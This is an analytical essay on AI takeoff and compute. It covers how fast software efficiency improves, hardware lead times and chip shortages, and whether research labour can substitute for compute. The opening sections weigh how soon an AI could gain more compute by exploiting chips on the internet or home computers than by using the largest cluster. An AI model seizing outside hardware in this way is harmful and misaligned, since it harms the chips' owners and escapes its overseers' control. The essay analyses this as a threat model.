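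The claim that an AI could exploit the internet months before it could exploit the fastest supercomputer can concern the amount of hardware as well as access to it. As software improves, an AI needs less hardware to reach a given milestone, so a large pool becomes sufficient before a smaller one does.

Suppose a pool has k times the compute of the largest cluster, and the hardware needed falls tenfold a year. If the milestone needs an amount R₀ today, after t months it needs R₀ × 10^(−t/12). The cluster, with compute C, is sufficient once this has fallen to C, and the pool is sufficient once it has fallen to kC. The pool reaches that point earlier by

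lead = 12 × log10(k) months

This comes to about 6 months for k = 3 and 18 months for k = 30. These values of k happen to be close to the real ratios. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet had 3.7 times the compute of the largest data centre, which gives a lead of 7 months. If 16 million H100s were running worldwide, k was 34 and the lead was just over 18 months.

Slower progress in software lengthens the lead. If the hardware requirement falls only threefold a year, the lead is one year for k = 3 and about three years for k = 30. Growth in hardware shortens the lead. If the cluster and the pool both triple in size each year while the requirement falls tenfold, the requirement falls thirtyfold a year relative to either of them, and the lead shrinks to 4 months for k = 3 and 12 months for k = 30.

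All of this assumes that an AI can use the whole pool as efficiently as it could use the cluster. If it can use only a fraction u of the pool, we have to replace k with u × k. When k is 34, the lead disappears if u falls to about 3%.

There are good reasons to expect a low figure. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. These companies can probably protect their machines about as well as the owner of the largest cluster can, so an AI that succeeds by attacking weaker targets might get none of that 71%. The table starts with all the AI chips in data centres and applies successive discounts. The third row assumes the AI can use one in ten of the remaining chips, and the fourth accounts for training across 10,000 groups, which takes six times as much computing power.

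| What the AI can use | Effective k | Lead over the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips running in data centres | 34 | 18 months |
| Only chips outside the five companies | 9.9 | 12 months |
| One in ten of those | 0.99 | none |
| One in ten of those, for training | 0.16 | 9 months behind |

For running copies of a finished model, the third row applies, and the internet is about as useful as the largest cluster. For training a new model, the cluster has enough computing power nine months before the internet does. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration. If the AI could use half of the chips outside the five companies, the internet would have enough computing power to run copies more than eight months before the cluster, and enough for training at about the same time.

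Home computers do worse. If an AI could fully use all of the imagined 100 million, k would be 4.3 and they would be sufficient nearly eight months before the largest cluster. If only a tenth were reachable and switched on, the largest cluster would be sufficient more than four months before they were. Most home computers would also have too little memory for a large model.

An AI working with its developer's permission avoids most of these discounts, because it could immediately run copies across the developer's whole fleet. A company's own data centres are therefore probably more useful to an early AI than a much larger number of chips on the internet.

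### How quickly can new hardware arrive?

A developer that needs more compute can rent chips at once if it needs only a few. Larger amounts take longer, because somebody has to build things first. Epoch AI estimated these lead times using figures from 2025:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
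| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new factory for the most advanced chips | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI argues that this will slow growth, because investors don't know how much money better AI will make. They would rather see what one tenfold increase earns before paying for the next, and longer lead times make them wait longer for each result. If the trend up to 2025 continued, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster by about 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

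Builders can sometimes beat these estimates. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Companies can also save time by applying for permits before they have raised all the money. AI and robots might speed up construction too, though this is speculative.

It isn't clear that the slowdown has begun. According to Epoch AI, the amount of new AI computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and buyers may just be between generations of chips. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects nothing much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the earlier trend, with sites of about 3.5 million H100s planned for the following winter.

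Another reason to expect slower growth at the leading developers is that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's stock of chips by taking a larger share of it. Together they used perhaps 15% to 20% of the total at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that they can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

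In 2026 the main problem has been getting chips. Chip production now limits how fast companies can build AI data centres, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30%.

The shortage is worse for memory and packaging than for processors. An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory and a packaging step that joins them. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. Factories could therefore make more AI processors by making fewer for phones and computers, but there is hardly any of this memory or packaging left to take from other customers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* suggests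 that memory was the tightest constraint in late 2025, when an executive at the memory company Micron described the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years.

Even so, supply is growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. That was twice the previous quarter's total and almost enough to fill two data centres the size of Colossus 2.

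Power may become a larger problem as sites grow. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the present record. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites reports that developers wait up to five years for transformers in some markets and four to seven years for grid connections in the busiest areas. Those are extreme cases, and some of the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

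The world's stock of AI chips would keep growing during a takeoff despite these delays. If it triples in a year, it grows by about 70% in six months, nearly all of it from orders that companies placed before the takeoff began. An AI could do little to raise that figure within six months, since even a large order of chips from existing factories takes about that long to arrive. But it could outbid other buyers for the new chips, or find ways to do more with the ones it already had.

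## How fast does AI software improve, and how much of the gain depends on more hardware?

By most estimates, better software cuts the compute needed to train a model of a given ability severalfold each year. Much of that gain may have depended on hardware growing at the same time, so progress could be much slower with a fixed stock of chips.

### How to measure algorithmic progress

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), and finding the smallest amount of training compute that reached it each year. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of those amounts over time, and the slope of the line is the rate of progress.

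Suppose the least compute any model used to reach a given score was 9 × 10^23 FLOP in 2023, 3 × 10^23 in 2024 and 10^23 in 2025. The requirement fell threefold each year. A factor of three is log2(3), or about 1.58 doublings, so software efficiency doubled about every 12 / 1.58 = 7.6 months.

This method only uses models near the chosen score, and there may be only a few. Another method uses every model with a known training budget. Researchers fit an equation that predicts performance from compute, training data and release date. They then use it to calculate how much extra compute would improve performance as much as a year of progress does, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the equation.

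Both methods rely on models that developers have already built. Researchers can also retrain old and new designs themselves under equal conditions. This gives the cleanest comparison, but it's expensive, so they usually use very small models.

### What the estimates measure

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted an equation to data on about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance at predicting text fell by a factor of about three each year.

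Newer estimates use broader measures of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, 2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's 2026 review, the paper's main method gives sixfold progress a year, and two other ways of analysing the data give tenfold and twentyfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used time horizons and estimated 3.5-fold progress a year.

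The cost of running a model has also fallen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Without that adjustment, prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

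| What falls while performance stays fixed | Yearly factor | Range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, by prediction of text | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 7.6 months |
| Training compute, by combined benchmarks | 6 | 2 to 50 | 4.6 months |
| Training compute, by time horizon | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 | 6.6 months |
| Running cost, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 | 7.1 months |
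| Price of running a model | 9 to 900 | | 1.2 to 3.8 months |

Training and running costs can fall for different reasons. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) thinks that running costs have fallen mainly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small models improve as the largest models do. If Byrnes is right, the fall in running costs has depended partly on expensive training runs, and it would slow if the largest models stopped growing.

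### Why the estimates differ so widely

Good data on software progress is scarce. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models improve so quickly that benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for comparing them. With only a few data points, a fitted trend can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, software would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

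Fitting an equation avoids this problem but introduces others. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, gains from one can be wrongly attributed to the other. Anson Ho, who led the study, accepts in a review for Epoch AI that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the published one.

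Most of the estimates also leave out much of post-training because little public data exists on how much compute it takes. This is a serious gap because early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved on some benchmarks by as much as they would have with about ten times more training compute. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a benchmark without making it equally useful elsewhere, which makes progress look faster than it is.

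Distillation also makes training look more efficient than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. Researchers who count only DistilBERT's compute will see a gain of more than thirtyfold, but that leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first.

Ho's best guess is that software efficiency, including gains from post-training, grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Several methods give estimates of at least a few-fold a year, but their agreement is only limited evidence because most of them rely on the same kind of patchy records.

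### Gains that grow with scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, a figure they attribute to the 2024 study.

They first trained small models with and without individual improvements, such as newer ways of adjusting the weights or keeping track of word order. Most of these changes improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes together, including a switch to the modern type of network, improved it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the effects of the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total came to about 76-fold.

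The researchers then looked for gains that increase with compute. The largest came from the Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The older LSTM networks processed a text one token at a time, whereas a Transformer can relate all the tokens in a passage to one another at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, and measured how their prediction error fell as compute (C) grew. After they subtracted the error that no model could avoid, the results closely followed

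- Transformer: error = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: error = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's error falls faster with compute because its exponent is larger. If we set the two errors equal and solve for compute, the Transformer's compute saving grows in proportion to C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the saving about 1.9 times as large. In the experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of error, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one.

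The other large gain came from how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the model and the text should grow equally, so the same increase would make each about 3.2 times as large. The correction makes almost no difference at some smaller scales but matters increasingly in very large runs.

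Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

So two changes account for 88% of the gain. In March 2024, Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only a sevenfold gain, about 20% of their total, but warned that it might have contributed more by making extra compute useful.

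The total of 3,360 is very uncertain because it extrapolates from tiny models across several orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They ran the final experiments in three days on eight older chips, and better settings might have narrowed the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer. The conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale is more reliable than the total, since it held when they changed these assumptions. However, it covers only pretraining up to 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

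Their list may even understate how much depends on scale. They count the mixture of experts, a design that uses only some parts of a network for each token, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this advantage grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One estimates a 7-fold advantage at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold advantage at 10^20 FLOP.

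### What happens if hardware stops growing?

Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 in a run of 10^24 FLOP and by a factor of 20 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer adopts it in 2024 at the smaller scale and moves to the larger one in 2025. Compared with the old method, the developer's software seems to have become twice as efficient in a year, even though the new method hasn't changed. On the same hardware, the saving would have stayed at a factor of 10.

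Whether this growth appears can depend on the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so a developer who already uses Transformers can't count on the 63% growth.

Forethought, a research organisation, calculates how much AI software would have improved from 2017 to 2025 if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. It uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, which had larger totals. The gain would have been 155-fold, compared with 21,400-fold as compute actually grew, and the doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of about 7.

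Even a 13-month doubling time may be too optimistic, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the single switch to the Transformer. If we count only the improvements that don't depend on scale, efficiency grew 2.6-fold in 11 years, or about 9% a year. At that rate, efficiency would take eight years to double.

I would not expect such slow progress from a freeze today, though, and neither figure is a forecast.

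The eight-year figure leaves out better data and all of post-training. Developers might also find new methods that work especially well at the scale they have already reached. Forethought argues that each increase in compute makes new methods worth using, and that researchers have had little time to explore the ones that suit today's largest runs. Progress during a freeze could therefore be faster or slower than the old figures imply.

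A freeze would also make some improvements harder to find. A method that helps only in large runs can look useless in a small test, so researchers without enough compute might discard a method as important as the Transformer. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale but failed at large scale.

Developers need compute both to make a discovery and to benefit from it. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* points out that a better training method doesn't improve existing models. The developer has to use compute to train with the new method, and a developer with a tenth of the compute can do that only a tenth as fast.

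### How much comes from better data?

Better training data may have contributed more to software progress than better algorithms, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers used to train models on largely unselected web text. They now process that text heavily, add text written by other AI models, and choose material suited to the tasks they care about.

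Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, with training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. They trained models using different combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 text was chosen by a program trained to pick out text that would improve a model's performance.

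Newer text improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and newer designs improved it 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold we would get by multiplying the two gains. The combined gain works out to 1.57-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months.

Training costs for a small model called nanochat suggest a similar rate of improvement. Nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but costs about $73 to train instead of $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from fitting the program to the chips. These are rough guesses, but if the hardware figure is right, software improved about 100-fold in seven years, doubling every 13 months. Both rates are slower than the usual estimates for large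 models, as we would expect if many gains depend on scale.

A hardware freeze might reduce the gains from better data less than the gains from better algorithms. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because they have little capacity for useless data, while a large model can learn from almost anything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data became harmful once there was enough compute. If selection does help less as models grow, a developer with fixed hardware could keep more of the gain from better data than one whose models keep growing.

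The supply of text is a different kind of limit. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and selecting more carefully can bring only limited gains. Developers can also pay experts or use AI to produce new material, but the experiment tested neither. Epoch AI notes in its review that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

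### What share of progress is due to software?

Whitfill and colleagues separated the effects of software and hardware by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Within a family, models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. That growth would have required effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves about 3.5-fold for software.

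Tadepalli uses this result to calculate that software contributed 46% of the combined growth in software and training compute. In natural logarithms, software grew by 1.27 a year and training compute by 1.50 (4.5-fold), so software's share is 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50). The uncertainty in Whitfill and colleagues' estimate gives a range of 31% to 71%.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress itself depends on experiment compute, so in their models much less than 46% of the growth would continue if hardware stopped growing. In the main model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons, and stopping it stops time horizons from growing in the long run. When they add human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45%. By the same arithmetic, a complete freeze would slow it by about 90%. These results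 follow from an assumption that research labour can do little to replace compute. The experiments on Llama and Qwen did not test that assumption.

The share also depends on the level of performance we choose. In chess, for example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second on a purpose-built supercomputer. A modern chess program running on a phone can beat any human while examining far fewer positions a second.

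Software's share of progress can depend on the level of performance at which it is measured. Suppose an old chess program needs a computer 10 times as fast as a new one does to play like a good amateur, 100 times as fast to play like a grandmaster, and 10,000 times as fast to play like today's best programs. The gap could widen because a program that judges positions badly gains less from looking further ahead. If computers became 1,000 times faster between the two programs, software accounts for 25% of the progress, counted in doublings, at the amateur level, 40% at the grandmaster level and 57% at the top. These figures are invented, but the software gain from the LSTM to the Transformer is also larger at lower levels of error. If no computer could bring the old program up to some level, software would account for all the progress in reaching it.

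### Could faster matrix multiplication save much compute?

Most of the arithmetic in training a language model is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two tables with n rows and n columns. Mathematicians have looked for methods with a lower exponent since the 1960s. As Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) explains, they can apply a fast method for small matrices to large ones by dividing the large ones into blocks. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer alone has n² numbers.

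In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for matrix multiplication that lowered the exponent from about 2.37 to 9/4, or 2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon set out the method explicitly. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof OpenAI released on 24 November that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The result refutes the long-standing conjecture that the exponent could come arbitrarily close to 2.

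A method with an exponent of 2.25 takes roughly c × n^2.25 operations, where c is a constant that depends on the method. The schoolbook method takes about n³, so the saving is a factor of roughly n^0.75 / c. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 1,000 / c. The exponent only describes how the work grows with n, so the saving also depends on c. The table shows the saving for three made-up values of c.

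| Rows and columns | c = 1 | c = 100 | c = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 178-fold | 1.8-fold | none |
| 10,000 | 1,000-fold | 10-fold | none |
| 100,000 | 5,623-fold | 56-fold | none |

With c = 10,000, the new method becomes worthwhile only for matrices with more than about 215,000 rows and columns, while those in language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands. Earlier record-holding methods had constants so large that nobody used them in practice. In May, Weinstein (2026) observed in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* that fast methods still struggled to beat conventional ones in everyday computing.

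Even a constant of 1 wouldn't make training 1,000 times faster, because the chip still has to move the numbers to and from memory. An H100 takes about a millisecond to multiply two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices by the schoolbook method, at its peak rate for 8-bit numbers. Reading both matrices from memory and writing the answer takes about a tenth of a millisecond. Faster arithmetic could therefore speed up the multiplication by only about tenfold, unless the memory became faster too. A tenfold speedup would equal about one year of software progress at Ho's best guess.

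The saving also grows with the size of the matrices, so developers with more hardware would gain more from it, as they did from the Transformer. The lower bound rules out any further reduction in the exponent, including a reduction to 2, which would have saved up to another factor of ten for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns. Developers can still look for methods with smaller constants, use less precise numbers, or design models that need fewer multiplications.

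## Can more research labour make up for a fixed supply of computers?

More research labour can partly make up for a shortage of computers, because good researchers waste fewer experiments. Nobody knows how far this can go. The main estimate from AI companies' own data supports opposite conclusions depending on what counts as an experiment.

The case for hardware as the limit is that researchers usually have to run experiments to find out whether an idea will improve a large model, and experiments take compute. Suppose a developer's chips can run 1,000 experiments a day and its 1,000 researchers get one each. If a million automated researchers replace them and the number of chips stays the same, each gets one experiment every 1,000 days. While they wait, they can plan more carefully and fix mistakes that would have spoiled a run. But once they have removed all the waste, the developer still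 gets a fixed number of results a day. Progress then slows as the easy ideas run out and each improvement takes more experiments than the last.

Automated researchers need chips too, which leaves fewer for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found no public data on how much inference compute developers use for research.

### The speed limit when compute is fixed

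Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

F = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- F is the pace of software progress, as a multiple of today's pace.
- K is the compute available for experiments, as a multiple of today's amount.
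- L is research labour, human and automated, as a multiple of today's amount.
- α is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
- ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a developer that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 (ρ above 0) and complements if σ is below 1 (ρ below 0).

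If labour and compute are complements (ρ is negative), a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on the pace of progress, however many researchers there are and however clever they are. As labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. With K fixed at 1, this leaves only the compute term, and F approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace, when ρ = −0.2, and 0.5^(−2), or 4 times, when ρ = −0.5.

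The table shows the pace for different amounts of labour, with compute fixed and equal weights.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.3 | 266 | 25,000 | none |

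With ten times the labour, σ makes little difference. With 1,000 times as much, a modest figure if one company could run millions of automated researchers, the pace ranges from 2 to 266 times today's, depending on σ. Small changes in σ matter most when σ is just below 1. Raising it from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, because the exponent 1/ρ grows without limit as ρ approaches zero. To forecast the later stages of a takeoff, we would need to know σ to within a few hundredths.

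According to Forethought, estimates from other industries put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap progress at roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. Researchers at Epoch AI have pointed to an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would put the cap at five or six times today's pace. They argued that this would stop a software-only acceleration early.

The weight α can matter as much as ρ, although Forethought treats it as less important. For a developer that spends efficiently, α is compute's current share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, α would be two-thirds, and the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 would fall from 32 to 7.6.

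We can also use the formula to find whether labour or compute limits progress more. With equal weights, ρ = −0.2 and 1,000 times today's labour, hardware would be the limit, because 10% more compute would speed up progress by about 8% and 10% more labour by only about 2%. With ρ = 0.5 instead, 10% more labour would speed up progress by almost 10%, and 10% more compute by only 0.3%.

These are large extrapolations, because in the studies of other industries the ratio of labour to capital often varied only about twofold. Studies over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks. One explanation is that a factory with too many workers for its machines can do little about it within a year, but can reorganise over a decade. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They may be able to divide up tasks differently that quickly, but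 this wouldn't help if they needed results that only large experiments could provide.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI companies, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method assumes that each company buys the cheapest mix of compute and labour that will produce the research it wants. In that case,

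ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of human staff, w is their pay and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ. If the price of compute halves and pay stays the same, a company with σ = 2 will use four times as much compute per employee, but one with σ = 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much. Each company has its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes over time within companies.

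Whitfill and Wu used this equation to estimate that σ is 2.58. At that value, compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of chips would set no upper limit on progress.

They then tried counting experiments instead of compute. If a method has to work in the largest models, researchers may need to test it at close to that size, and such tests become more expensive as the models grow. The number of these near-frontier experiments is

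E = x × K/T

where T is the compute used for training and x is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of experiments grew too.

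The same trends support both answers. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as we would expect if compute can replace people. But training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. The companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments even as their price rose, which suggests that people couldn't replace them.

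Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as a proxy for pay relative to compute prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

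The paper describes its results as similar in every case, but one of its estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is below 1. If σ is 0.89, the two are weak complements, and adding labour alone can raise the pace of research to at most about 325 times today's, assuming equal weights on compute and labour. The finding that they are substitutes therefore depends on how we calculate the price of compute.

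After allowing for errors in the data, the main estimates have standard errors of 0.66 when counting compute and 0.42 when counting experiments. Their 95% ranges are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. These don't overlap, so the choice of equation matters more than chance variation in the sample.

The weakest part of Whitfill and Wu's study is its data on research compute. It comes from one news report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. K/T is therefore always one-third, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't vary across companies or years. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong.

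The ratio also conflicts with Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI that year, which imply that other research used about nine times as much compute as final training, not a third as much. The two sources may define training differently. An error of the same size every year wouldn't affect the estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could distort it.

There are also smaller problems. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. The usual ways of calculating standard errors are unreliable with only four companies.

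This sample is too weak to show whether σ is above or below 1, but it suggests that the answer depends heavily on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, Whitfill and Wu think a software-only intelligence explosion is implausible, because it would require new ideas to become easier to find as software improved.

Later work has left the question open. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive. They asked AI companies to publish how much compute goes to each kind of experiment and how this changes over time. Tadepalli's October model of AI research doesn't include experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run randomised trials, which could directly measure how well labour substitutes for compute.

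### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Researchers could get round a shortage of compute by testing ideas in small models and extrapolating to large ones. Chan and colleagues point out that extrapolating from very small scales already works in some cases, and they think further research could improve it. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, better extrapolation raises x. If x went from 1,000 to 10,000, researchers would learn as much as if they had ten times the compute.

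A high x isn't enough on its own, though. If x stays at 1,000 while the largest models grow tenfold, each useful experiment needs ten times the compute. To avoid this, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large models, which may be hardest for ideas that only show their value at scale, as the Transformer did.

Forethought argues that near-frontier experiments can't be essential, because algorithmic progress hasn't slowed down even though the world can run fewer of them than it could ten years ago. Over that time, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. This is good evidence against an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) close to zero.

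It is weaker evidence against a σ of, say, 0.7, because the leading developers do much of the research and their own compute has grown faster than the world's. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments that can be run falls by 20% a year for a company whose compute quadruples and by 40% for a world whose compute triples. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The extra researchers could have made up for a modest loss of experiments.

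Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. A developer with 10^24 FLOP for experiments can run 50 tests if each test model takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. If software efficiency doubles, the developer can train equally capable test models with half the compute and run 100 tests. It might also be able to run twice as many automated researchers. With constant returns to scale, as in the formula above, doubling both the experiments and the researchers doubles the pace of research, so the fixed supply of computers no longer puts a ceiling on that pace.

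Better software lets a developer run more experiments on the same computers only if tests on models of the same ability remain useful. If the developer instead uses the software to train a more capable frontier model with the same compute, and needs to test ideas at 1% of that compute, it can't run any more tests than before. The developer could avoid this by holding the frontier model's ability fixed for a while and using better software only to reduce the compute it needs. It could then run many more AI researchers and experiments, but the AI researchers would be no smarter until it trained a larger model.

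### Better experiments, or none at all

Better researchers could also get more out of their experiments, partly by stopping bad runs early. Suppose nine experiments in ten fail, and a skilled researcher can recognise a failure after a tenth of the run. Ten experiments would then take as much compute as 1.9 full runs, so the developer could test about five times as many ideas. In this example the saving can't exceed tenfold, however early the researcher spots failures, because the one successful experiment still has to run to the end.

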